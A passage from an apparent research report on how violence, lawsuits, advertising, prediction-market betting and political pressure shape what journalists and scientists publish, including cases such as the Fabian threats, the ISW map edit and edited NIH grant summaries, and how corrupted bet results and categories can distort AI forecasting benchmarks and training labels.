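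Some effects lasted longer than the fall in posts. Using the Mexican censuses of 2010 and 2015, Jurado and Morales found that the share of people working as journalists fell, relative to similar occupations, in places with more killings. Those who remained tended to be younger and were less likely to be married or have children. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model of bribes and threats, violence discourages able people from public office, and it may have discouraged able people from journalism too. Younger reporters may be just as good, but they have had less time to find sources inside a police force or a town hall. An outlet can therefore return to 850 posts a month and still be less able to uncover a difficult story.

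### Vaguer stories and fewer critical headlines

Counts of posts or incidents cannot detect softer wording. In *How Violence Against Journalists Affects the News*, Dorff, Henry and Ley looked for it by measuring how often crime stories in *Reforma*, one of Mexico's leading national newspapers, named the people and groups involved. Across more than 8,000 stories from 2006 to 2016, the reporting became less specific when attacks on journalists increased and more specific when the homicide rate increased.

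Stories were vaguer when there was more violence against journalists, but not when there were more homicides overall. This helps rule out the possibility that reporters were too busy to find out who was behind each killing, because more homicides should then have led to vaguer stories. Still, this is one newspaper over eleven years, and other things in Mexico changed during that time. The statistical analysis also used the total number of names in each month, which could fall because *Reforma* ran fewer crime stories or because each story contained fewer names.

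*Reforma* also kept some of the detail in sensitive stories by leaving off the reporter's name. Dorff and colleagues found that in months when the paper ran more unsigned stories, it also named more criminals. A filter that preferred articles with a named author because they look more trustworthy would therefore throw out some of the most informative reporting on Mexican crime.

In 2011, hundreds of Mexican newspapers and broadcasters publicly agreed not to use criminals' language or publish the messages that criminals left at crime scenes, so as to avoid spreading propaganda. They also agreed to make clear who had committed each act of violence. *Reforma* did not sign, and the agreement included no way to check whether signatories followed it. If they all had, a reader comparing ten of their newspapers would have found the same omission in each.

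Government officials, as well as criminals, attack journalists in Mexico. *Strategic Allies and the Survival of Critical Media under Repressive Conditions* (Salazar, 2019) examined attacks by officials, excluding the police and the army. The study sampled 1,217 front-page headlines from 62 local newspapers between 2011 and 2013 and classed 14% of them as critical of the state government. Each additional attack in a state was associated with 3.9% to 7.7% fewer critical headlines, depending on the statistical model.

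Officials have more reason to attack newspapers that criticise them, which by itself would make attacks and criticism rise together. Salazar found the opposite, which makes it more plausible that the attacks deterred criticism. The evidence is still fairly thin, because the analysis covers only 74 combinations of state and year, and states where officials beat up reporters probably differ from other states in many ways that affect the press.

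Salazar also asked whether newspapers can withstand attacks better when they have allies, namely human rights organisations, opposition parties and other newspapers. States with more of these did have more critical headlines, and Salazar concludes that allies can protect critical journalism. But the study's own predictions do not show that allies made each attack less effective:

| Human rights organisations in the state | Critical headlines with no attacks | Critical headlines with 16 attacks |
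|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 5.8% |
| 57 | 39% | 6% |

A state with 57 organisations starts with far more criticism and loses nearly all of that advantage by the sixteenth attack. Criticism fell more steeply there, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the organisations were shielding newspapers. The organisations may encourage critical reporting, or they may be more common where it already exists. Having more newspapers in a state did not clearly reduce the effect of an attack either, which fits the earlier suggestion that having many outlets protects better against bribes than against violence.

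### Online abuse

Most journalists who face threats work outside places like northern Mexico and usually receive the threats by email or on social media. According to the UNESCO statement on Prachatai English, 75% of women journalists in a survey by the International Center for Journalists reported online violence. In 2025, 42% said online attacks had led to abuse, threats or violence offline, up from 20% in 2020. People who have suffered abuse may be more likely to respond to surveys like this one.

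These figures support the premise that pressure reaches journalists, but they do not show what the journalists published afterwards. The Mexican results do not show this either, because there is no reason to think that the effect of insults is a fixed fraction of the effect of a murder. The figure for offline attacks does suggest why online abuse might change what journalists publish. If a reporter believes that a threatening message could be followed by a visit to the house, the next story seems more dangerous, even if the sender has done nothing offline.

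Comparing a reporter's work before and after a wave of abuse could overstate the effect of the abuse. Abuse tends to follow an unusually controversial article, and the reporter's next few articles would probably have been less controversial anyway. The reporter would appear to have become more cautious even if the abuse had no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing reporters who wrote similar articles, only some of whom were abused.

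An experiment would be better still. Sending abuse to randomly chosen journalists would be unethical, but researchers could give randomly chosen journalists something that reduces the abuse, such as an assistant who screens their messages, and see whether they write more about the subjects that attract it. If they did, that would be good evidence that the abuse had been discouraging them from covering those subjects.

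### Lawsuits

The effect of defamation law is hard to isolate because a country's newspapers all work under much the same rules. Researchers can compare countries, such as Australia and the United States, by counting how often their newspapers print accusations against named people. American law makes it especially hard for officials and public figures to win a libel case, so if fear of lawsuits matters, American newspapers should print more such accusations. But a difference could also come from the countries' journalistic traditions, or from how much wrongdoing there is to report. Some of the additional accusations might also be false, in which case the stricter law would be preventing errors as well as suppressing facts.

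A change within one country can provide a cleaner test. In the United States, ABC News settled a defamation suit by Donald Trump in December 2024, and Paramount, which owns CBS, settled another of his lawsuits in July 2025. The settlements show that the companies preferred paying to continuing the cases, but they are not evidence that either network's journalists then covered Trump differently.

To find out, researchers could take events that every network could have covered, such as court rulings against the administration, and measure how much each network covered them before and after the settlements. They could then compare ABC and CBS with networks that had not settled, as Jurado and Morales compared outlets that had lost a journalist with outlets that had not.

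The comparison would have the same weakness, possibly a worse one. Editors at other networks also read about the settlements and may have concluded that their networks could be next. If all the networks softened their coverage by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference between them.

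## Advertising money and bets that depend on what is published

Lawsuits are hard to study partly because nobody records how threatened an editor felt. Advertising is easier to study because governments and companies record what they spend in each newspaper, and researchers can compare that spending with the coverage. Prediction markets can also put financial pressure on journalists, because a news report or a map may decide which bettors get paid. Large statistical studies have examined advertising, but the evidence on betting is limited to a few well-documented cases.

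### Government advertising in Argentina

*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compares how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to corruption in the national government then in office with how much the government spent each month on advertising in each newspaper. A research assistant measured this coverage on every front page from 1998 to 2007, counting a story that filled half the page as 0.5, and the daily figures were added up for each month.

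When government advertising in a newspaper was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), the newspaper gave 0.23 fewer front pages a month to the government's scandals, a reduction of 18% of a standard deviation in coverage. This was noticeable but far from a blackout, since the largest scandal, an accusation that officials had bribed senators in 2000, still filled the equivalent of 50.6 front pages.

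Political sympathy, rather than money, could explain the difference. A government may prefer to advertise in newspapers that already like it, and those newspapers may go easy on it without being paid to. Di Tella and Franceschelli tested this explanation, which they call "affinity", by comparing each newspaper with itself under the same president, since a newspaper's sympathy for a president should not change much from month to month. The relationship between advertising and coverage remained. They found no such relationship for scandals that did not involve the government, so newspapers with more government advertising were not simply less interested in corruption.

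These tests do not rule out retaliation for unfavorable coverage. In December 2002 the provincial newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising that same month. If the national government did the same, low advertising and heavy scandal coverage would appear together even if no editor had softened their coverage. That would show that officials applied pressure, but not that it changed what newspapers published. Di Tella and Franceschelli say their results are correlations and do not provide a clear causal story.

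The study may also miss some of the effect. It can detect a newspaper that covers a scandal less than usual when its advertising is high, but if all four newspapers were equally biased, it would not detect the bias.

### Why car recalls make a better test

Most studies of advertisers' influence on news coverage have trouble separating it from the influence of readers. If a newspaper in an oil town publishes little about climate change, it may be pleasing the oil companies that advertise in it, or the many readers who work for them. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2017), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, avoided this problem by studying car safety recalls, which manufacturers would like newspapers to say little about but car owners want to know about.

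The researchers collected more than 13,600 articles about car recalls from 115 US daily newspapers between 2000 and 2014. They matched these with how much advertising each of the nine largest manufacturers bought in each newspaper, and with surveys of which cars local people owned. Newspapers were less likely to report a manufacturer's recalls, and published fewer articles about them, when that manufacturer had advertised more with them over the previous two years. The effect was strongest for recalls that involved more vehicles and more dangerous defects. Newspapers covered a recall more where more people owned the recalled brand, as we would expect if readers wanted the coverage and advertisers didn't.

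Beattie and colleagues also addressed the possibility that friendly newspapers attract advertising. Their analysis removed any lasting tendency of a newspaper to favor a particular manufacturer, so the result could not come from a Detroit newspaper that had always favored Ford. Retaliation is a less likely explanation than in Argentina, because the advertising came before the recall. Spending between six months and two years beforehand had the largest effect, and spending in the last few months had none. This looks more like an editor protecting a business relationship than a manufacturer paying to suppress one story. A similar pattern could still arise if a newspaper became friendlier to a manufacturer for some other reason and then won more of its advertising.

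The study includes a simple model of when suppression pays. Leaving out recalls makes a newspaper less useful, so it loses some readers. The least advertising revenue that would make up for this is

a = (ρ − m) × ξ × p × v

Here ρ is the price of a copy, m is the cost of producing it, p is the chance of a recall, and v is the value to a reader of news about the recall. The last term, ξ, measures how many readers are close to subscribing or cancelling. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 potential readers, earns $100 a year from each subscriber, and would gain 2% of them as subscribers by covering recalls reliably. If it suppressed the recalls, it would forgo 2,000 subscribers and $200,000 a year, so it should refuse any advertising deal worth less than that. If a rival newspaper opens and readers become quicker to switch, so that the 2% becomes 5%, an advertiser would have to offer at least $500,000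 a year to keep the recalls out of the paper.

The results agree with this reasoning. Newspapers favoured their advertisers more in places with fewer newspapers. They also did so more when they faced more competition from online platforms for advertising, probably because losing an advertiser would hurt them more. The internet may therefore give readers more outlets to choose from while making each local newspaper easier for advertisers to influence.

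Beattie and colleagues also found more fatal accidents involving a manufacturer's vehicles in the month after a recall when the manufacturer had advertised more beforehand. They call this evidence suggestive. Missing coverage of recalls is fairly easy for an AI developer to detect, because the US road safety agency publishes every recall and the developer can check newspapers against its list. Missing coverage of corruption in Argentina is harder to detect, because nobody publishes a complete list of the corruption that newspapers there could have reported.

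### How a prediction market settles a bet

An advertiser usually cares about a newspaper's coverage of one company or government, while a prediction market can create a financial stake in almost any fact, even one nobody cared about the day before.

Settling a bet on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, goes roughly as follows:

1. The market publishes a yes-or-no question with rules, a deadline and often a resolution source, the publication that will decide the answer.
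2. Traders buy "Yes" or "No" shares from one another. A winning share pays $1 and a losing share nothing, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%.
3. After the event or the deadline, someone proposes a result based on the rules and the source.
4. If nobody objects, the result stands. If traders dispute it, people who hold a particular cryptocurrency token vote on the answer.
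5. Polymarket pays the winners.

Kalshi, Polymarket's main US competitor, settles its own markets, and the two do not always agree. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*, describes a bet on whether Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She appeared in the halftime show, but it was unclear whether her appearance counted as performing. Polymarket paid out, while Kalshi called the event ambiguous.

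Bettors cannot change the rules after they buy, but some can try to influence the source. For someone who stands to lose $900,000, even a 1% chance of getting a reporter to change a sentence is worth $9,000.

### The Fabian case

On 10 March 2026, during Iran's war with Israel, an explosion shook a forest about 500 metres from homes in the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported on its live blog that a missile had hit an open area and hurt nobody. He describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026).

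Polymarket was running a bet called "Iran strikes Israel on…?", with more than $14 million wagered on 10 March. Under its rules, an intercepted missile would not count as a strike, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. Anyone who had bet "No" would therefore win if the explosion came from an intercepted missile, and lose if Fabian's report was right.

A man calling himself Aviv sent the first message, an ordinary request for a correction, claiming that the city and the ambulance service now said only an interceptor fragment had fallen. Fabian replied that the military had told him it was a warhead, and that a fragment would not normally cause such a large explosion. The next day someone called Daniel began asking for the same change, promising that Fabian would "gain a good source" if he made it. More messages arrived by email, on Discord and on X. One contained a screenshot of a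 forged reply in which Fabian appeared to tell Daniel that the missile had been intercepted and that he would fix the article. The forgery also circulated on X, where it could mislead other bettors and the people voting on the result.

Then a journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request that Fabian change the story. When the journalist asked why, the acquaintance admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered a share of the winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian.

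Shortly after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim began sending Fabian threats on WhatsApp. He wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He also offered Fabian the chance to "end this with money in your pocket". Haim described Fabian's neighbourhood and family and sent a series of deadlines, one ending with "86 minutes left". Dal Bó and colleagues modelled this combination of threat and bribe, but with public officials as the targets instead of reporters.

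Fabian refused, went to the police and published his account. According to Techdirt (2026), the threats stopped almost immediately after he went public. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

Fabian considered changing the report but left it as it was. He told the *Washington Post*, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), that he had thought, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter." The report was a 150-word item about an explosion in the woods, and under the earlier decision rule, it takes little pressure to suppress a story worth so little. He left it alone because he thought the gamblers would make more demands if they learned that threats worked.

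He may still write differently in future. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Techdirt quotes, he said the bettors were now in the back of his mind whenever he reported something: "What if the Polymarket bettors are betting on this tweet?" That could make him check facts more carefully, or leave out details that someone might bet on.

The bettors' factual question had some basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the Israeli military's daily report did not mention a missile strike on 10 March, and a spokesperson had no further information when the *Post* asked. Fabian was probably right, because he had footage of the explosion, witnesses and verbal confirmation from the military. But he said he would not usually follow up on such a minor blast. Anyone checking the answer later would have had few other reports to consult.

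The *Post* also found that only about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors wagered another $7 million while the result was in dispute. These figures are lower than Fabian's $14 million, perhaps because the *Post* counted the bets differently. Most of the money seems to have arrived after the explosion. By then people were betting on how the token holders would vote, which made it more profitable to change the evidence those voters would see.

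### The Institute for the Study of War's map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket has used it to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. According to Meduza (2025), Polymarket had nearly 100 active bets on the war by mid-November 2025, with almost $100 million at stake.

One of these bets was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Under the rules, as reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, the answer would be "Yes" if ISW's map showed any part of one particular intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

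Someone at ISW then edited the map to show a Russian advance over the intersection, though there was no sign that one had happened. Polymarket paid out, and the edit was gone by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the total wagered at $1.3 million and the largest possible profit at 33,000%. To make that much, a trader had to buy "Yes" shares at about a third of a cent each.

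The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its map on the night of 15–16 November. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance appeared on the map earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. ISW's statement did not mention betting, but the institute separately told 404 Media that it strongly objected to people using its maps to settle bets.

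On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the person, but ISW did not confirm this. The timing makes a connection to the bet very likely, but there is no public proof that the editor had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

ISW now posts a notice on the map while its staff are changing it, to warn readers that it is not yet the official assessment for the day, and a second notice when the changes are final. The notices give other publications and markets a clear version to rely on. A bet could still pay out on an unfinished map if the rules allowed any red shading to count.

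ISW corrected the map within hours, but the bet's result did not change. Anyone who later learns from the result instead of the map will learn the version that ISW withdrew.

### A weather sensor in Paris

Settling bets with instruments, which cannot be threatened, may not prevent manipulation. In April 2026, a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport that Polymarket used for bets on Paris temperatures recorded two unexpected spikes to 22°C, and somebody may have tampered with it. KEYT reports that temperatures had averaged 18°C on the afternoon of the first spike, and that a user won $14,000. The second spike came nine days later, on 15 April. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader who had bet $119 made a profit of $21,398.

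No other weather station in the area recorded the second spike. Online forum users suggested that someone had held a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer near the sensor, and the French weather service complained to the airport police about tampering. The cause was still unconfirmed in late April. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, but bettors have the same incentive to tamper with that one.

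### Kalshi and Juice Reel

A prediction market can also have a financial stake in what researchers publish about it. In early 2026 Jordan Bender, an analyst at the bank Citizens, used data from a small company, Juice Reel, to compare betting losses. According to Slashdot's summary, *Kalshi Claims 'Extortion,' Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses*, the bottom quarter of prediction-market users lost about 28 cents of every dollar they wagered in their first three months, compared with about 11 cents on traditional betting sites.

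Kalshi told Bloomberg that the analysis was wrong and part of an "extortion" plot by Juice Reel. Juice Reel's founder called that a "complete fabrication" and said Kalshi had tried to pressure him to say the data was inaccurate, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Claims 'Extortion,' Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses* (2026). Hours later Kalshi withdrew the accusation. Rude Vulture quotes the company as saying "we don't believe the intention was extortion", though it still disagreed with the analysis and was reviewing whether Juice Reel had a legal right to collect the data. The founder replied that users are entitled to their own transaction histories, and Bender stood by the work.

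If the founder's account is right, Kalshi tried to change a source's published data, and the numbers stayed the same because he and Bender refused. But Kalshi may have sincerely objected to the analysis, in which case asking for a correction was reasonable. The public record does not show which is true. Either way, the accusation of extortion was irrelevant to whether 28 cents was the right figure, and the legal review could have given Juice Reel a reason to back down even if its data was correct.

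### The defence of prediction markets

The main argument for prediction markets is that they reward people for being right. Bettors lose money when they are wrong about an election, whereas television pundits usually keep their jobs. This gives people with good information a reason to bet, and their bets move the price closer to the true probability. Some supporters welcome bets by insiders because they reveal information that the public would not otherwise have. In an interview titled *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about these markets, argues that the media could benefit from watching them.

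This is a good argument about forecasts, but it assumes that bettors cannot change the result. A trader who can influence the reporter or tamper with the thermometer used to settle a bet can make money without predicting the result, and may find this cheaper than research.

Supporters can also point out that people bet on both sides of these markets, so each "No" bettor who wanted Fabian to change his report had a counterpart who wanted him to leave it alone. The bets also leave a public record. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the winning Paris bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual one, according to Michigan Public. When an advertiser calls an editor about a recall, there may be no record of the call and nobody else with money at stake in the story. A larger share of tampering may therefore be discovered with prediction markets than with advertising, though the known cases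 can't show how much goes unnoticed.

Platforms do punish offenders. Polymarket issued bans in the Fabian case, and Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). Kalshi has also introduced employment checks for traders in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. These checks could stop a map researcher from betting under their own name. They would be less effective against a stranger like Haim, and a ban is a small punishment compared with a $900,000 loss.

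The Intercept (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if nobody cheated: reporting the odds crowds out reporting on substance, such as what candidates would do in office. Newsrooms also have a growing financial interest in the markets. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a series of deals between prediction markets and news publishers since November 2025. If these deals become an important source of income, newspapers may hesitate to investigate the markets, much as they hesitated to report recalls of their advertisers' products.

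### Prosecutions and new rules

Most of the legal action so far concerns people who traded on secrets or influenced the event itself. In February 2026 Fabian reported that Israel had indicted a military reservist and a civilian for using classified information to bet on Polymarket. *Kalshi CEO clashes with disgraced former Congressman George Santos* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Santos had to pay $35,000 after the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of these markets, found that he had manipulated Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Israeli police began investigating the threats against Fabian.

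In March 2026 the CFTC also told exchanges that they were responsible for making sure their contracts were not easy to manipulate. In June it proposed a test for whether certain contracts were against the public interest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the factors included the risk of manipulation and "settlement integrity deficits". Assessing these factors comes close to assessing whether someone could corrupt the resolution source.

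The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. It gives the agency a 90-day process for reviewing and possibly blocking contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). A separate rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities. It starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

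Identity data could help investigators find someone who threatens a reporter over a bet. The war bets in the Fabian and ISW cases could also fall within the first rule's categories if a US exchange offered them. But the rules apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC, and the Paris bet took place on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange. People who want to bet on a war may keep using overseas exchanges.

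### How settled bets become AI data

To test whether a language model can forecast, developers need questions whose answers it could not have seen in training. Prediction markets supply thousands of them, each with a deadline and a recorded result. ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes some questions from Polymarket and other forecasting platforms. It generates others from datasets such as stock prices and records of armed conflict. Until a market question is settled, ForecastBench uses the current market forecast as the answer. A forged screenshot that moved the price could therefore affect a model's score in the meantime.

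Market results can also train a model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, published in 2025, Turtel and colleagues gave a language model questions from Polymarket with related news headlines. The model stated a probability, and training rewarded it according to how close that was to the eventual result. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the model's probability of "Yes", and y is 1 if the market settled on "Yes" and 0 if it settled on "No". The formula doesn't account for whether anyone disputed the result. If a model had given the Russian advance in Myrnohrad a 1% chance, its penalty would have been 0.0001 with the correct answer, but 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, with the result that Polymarket recorded. Training on that question would have pushed the model towards a worse understanding of the war.

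One wrong result among thousands does little harm, but errors concentrated in one kind of question do more. Suppose somebody turns a true "No" into a false "Yes" in five of every 1,000 markets. A model trained on the results gets the lowest average penalty by matching how often markets settle on "Yes", which is now slightly more often than the events happen. The table shows the effect on questions with different true probabilities, assuming shares are priced at those probabilities.

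| True chance of the event | Forecast that training rewards | Relative error | Payout on $100 of "Yes" shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 50% too high | $10,000 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 5% too high | $1,000 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% too high | $200 |

The error matters most for unlikely events, which are also where a successful manipulator makes the most money. The ISW and Paris bets both paid out on long shots. If a model trained on such results were used to win bets, it should raise its forecasts. But somebody deciding whether to leave a town near the front needs to know how likely soldiers are to arrive, rather than how likely a map is to show that they have.

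Even an honestly settled bet can teach a model something false if developers keep the question and payout but drop the rules, because details of the contract then look like facts about the event. Polymarket's "Iran strikes Israel on…?" sounds like a question about whether Iranian weapons hit Israel, but under its rules, an intercepted missile that fell on a house would not have counted as a strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Kalshi refused to pay people who had bet on Ayatollah Ali Khamenei losing power in Iran, because its policy forbids betting on a person's death.

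Developers could remove markets whose results traders formally disputed. That would exclude the bet on Fabian's missile, but it would miss markets that settled on a false result before anyone noticed. It would also make the benchmark easier by removing some of the hardest questions, on which honest sources disagree.

Betting sites can also supply training text, and some of it is unreliable for reasons unrelated to how bets are settled. *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) examined AI-written news timelines on 152 Polymarket pages, each for a market with at least $1 million at stake. Researchers sent the Associated Press 353 links that the timelines had presented as its stories, and the agency confirmed that none were authentic. One entry falsely reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. Polymarket labels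 the timelines as experimental and says they play no part in deciding bets. A crawler that copied the page could still collect the false report along with the market's real prices.

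## Pressure on scientists, security researchers and official statisticians

An expert's work is usually harder to check than a report like Emanuel Fabian's. A bettor who doubted his account of a missile strike could look for other people who had seen the explosion. If a security researcher finds a flaw in hospital software and keeps quiet, months may pass before someone else, possibly a criminal, finds it. No newspaper can survey enough employers to replace the government's monthly count of jobs. As in Besley and Prat's model, facts that only one source can find are the easiest to suppress, and much of what experts know consists of such facts.

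Pressure can also reach scientists earlier in their work than it reaches reporters. A reporter usually has a story before anyone tries to stop it, but a scientist often has to apply for funding years before there is a result. Applicants describe the planned work in a short summary, which officials and critics can search for words they dislike. A scientist who fears this scrutiny can change the research or describe the same research in different words. Most of the evidence is about wording, because changes in wording are easier to count.

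### The grants that Congress questioned in 2003

In July 2003 a member of Congress, Patrick Toomey, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Four of the grants funded research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of whom studied sexual behaviour, drug use or other subjects related to HIV. NIH reviewed every grant, judged them all sound and cancelled none.

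Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the 162 researchers whose grants had come under attack, then sent a survey to all of them. Of the 82 who answered, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of new applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

About a quarter went further. Seven percent redesigned their studies to make them less sensitive, in one case by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Another 17% dropped studies or did not renew them. Four of the 82 changed careers or moved because of the controversy, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

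More than half of the respondents thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they expected their self-censorship to protect them.

The survey took place about three years after the controversy and had no comparison group, so some of these researchers might have changed direction anyway. People who refused to answer may also have differed from those who answered. Three declined because they feared the data would be subpoenaed, while others were eager to speak out. But even if none of the 80 who didn't respond had dropped a study, the 17% would still amount to about 9% of everyone whose grants came under attack, which is a substantial effect given that nobody lost a grant.

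Kempner also noted that once researchers had removed the obvious keywords, a keyword search could no longer show whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

### Changed words and changed research in 2025

The same problem returned on a larger scale in 2025, after President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The number of National Science Foundation grants that mentioned "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to an analysis by the news site Grist in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). That is an 83% fall, although the article gives it as 77%. The count would also have fallen if the foundation had awarded fewer grants overall.

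BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study of 17,701 new NIH grants, in which the rate of diversity-related words fell 25% between January 2024 and June 2025. The steepest drop, of 51%, came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. Some applicants may have been reacting to the election, but people may also have edited the grant summaries later. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 22.8% of summaries with flagged words had changed even where NIH had issued the grant before Trump's inauguration. Only 0.8% of summaries without such words had changed. The summary of a grant dated November 2024 can therefore contain text written in 2025.

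In March 2025 NIH told its staff to review grants for DEI content before releasing money. If a grant contained DEI-related language but did not support DEI activities, staff were to ask for a new version without that language. A federal court struck the policy down in June. By the end of the fiscal year in September, 39.7% of the continuing grants that had contained flagged words no longer contained any, compared with 0.08% the year before. Phrases like "a minority of cells" usually stayed in, so the editing was not a simple search and replace.

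Some of the deleted words were informative. For example, among new grants with trials that reported who took part, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the title named Black people than when the summary did not mention them.

NIH also uses these summaries to count its spending. Software assigns each grant to some of more than 300 categories, including minority health, based on its title, abstract, statement of relevance and aims. If a summary is changed from asthma in Hispanic children to asthma in children, the researchers may still enrol only Hispanic children, but the software can no longer identify the project as minority health research.

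Xie and colleagues followed the same projects from one year to the next and compared their summaries with the records of their clinical trials, which the NIH review did not cover:

| | Summary unchanged | Summary no longer named the group |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that kept the minority health category | 99.4% | 15.7% |
| Active trials that were later stopped, suspended or withdrawn | 2.5% | 4.5% |
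| Trials that dropped the group from their entry criteria | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| Cases in which a project registered a new trial naming the group | 6.2% | 6.4% |

The label changed far more than the trials did. The difference in entry criteria could be important, but it could also be due to chance, because it involves seven of 45 trials in one group and five of 105 in the other. Many changes in research would also take longer than a year or two to appear in these records.

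Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose edits had removed a group's name. They judged that 49 had also changed an aim or another part of the study concerning that group, while 20 had changed only the wording. A third reviewer had to settle nearly half of the comparisons because the others disagreed. The summaries alone do not show whether a rewritten aim describes a different study or the same study in safer terms. Seventeen projects had the best earlier evidence of minority health research but then lost that category. Reviewers agreed that seven of them still showed such research in 2025–26. For five of those seven, the evidence was a trial still listed as active.

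The missing labels distort the spending figures. NIH's published total for minority health research fell from $2.61 billion in 2024 to $1.94 billion in 2025. Among the grants Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the net fall came from projects that still had funding but were no longer counted in the category after their summaries stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. A reader of the totals would therefore overestimate how much of this research had lost funding, though most of the fall had other causes.

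An AI developer might use NIH's categories as labels for training a system to classify research. The developer would find no mistakes by comparing each label with its summary, because the software classified the edited text correctly. The developer would have to compare the labels with older summaries or trial records to discover that a project had lost its label while the work continued.

Editing a grant's wording did not always prevent its termination. Xie and colleagues found that 46.7% of grants naming sexual and gender minorities appeared on a list of terminated grants at some point, compared with 4.8% of all grants. Most of the terminated grants may since have been reinstated. The gap remained large after the researchers accounted for the number of flagged words in each grant, which suggests that officials objected to the subject and not just the vocabulary.

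It is often unclear who decided on an edit, since a researcher might rewrite a summary unprompted or at an official's request. An analyst quoted in the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* suspects that some applicants have removed the language but continue the same research. That possibility gives supporters and opponents of the policy the same reason to distrust word counts. The edits have also lasted. Of 200 projects whose summaries dropped a group's name in 2025, only three named it again in 2026. Government Executive (2026) reported that NIH grants still had to pass a text review and be deemed "clean" before receiving money.

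### Economists with no grant to lose

Economists commonly post working papers before a journal reviews them, and federal officials do not control what the papers say. If the wording of these papers also changed, that would suggest caution had spread beyond grant applications. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, collected 28,081 economics papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They searched the abstracts for 197 terms that federal agencies had reportedly flagged. Because "equity" in an economics paper may mean shares in a company, they then used a language model to pick out the uses that concerned gender, race or the environment.

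They then compared US universities that get an above-average share of their research money from the federal government with those that get a smaller share. After 2024, the share of papers using flagged terms in these contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. This is a sizeable change, given that about 11% of papers in the sample used such terms.

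The result is also fragile. A gap this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time if nothing had changed. When the researchers classified each author by their own university, instead of classifying the whole team, the gap shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A count of abstracts with any flagged word, whatever its meaning, showed no relative fall.

The gap persisted when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding. This makes self-censorship a more likely explanation than the loss of particular grants, though universities may also have privately advised their staff to be careful.

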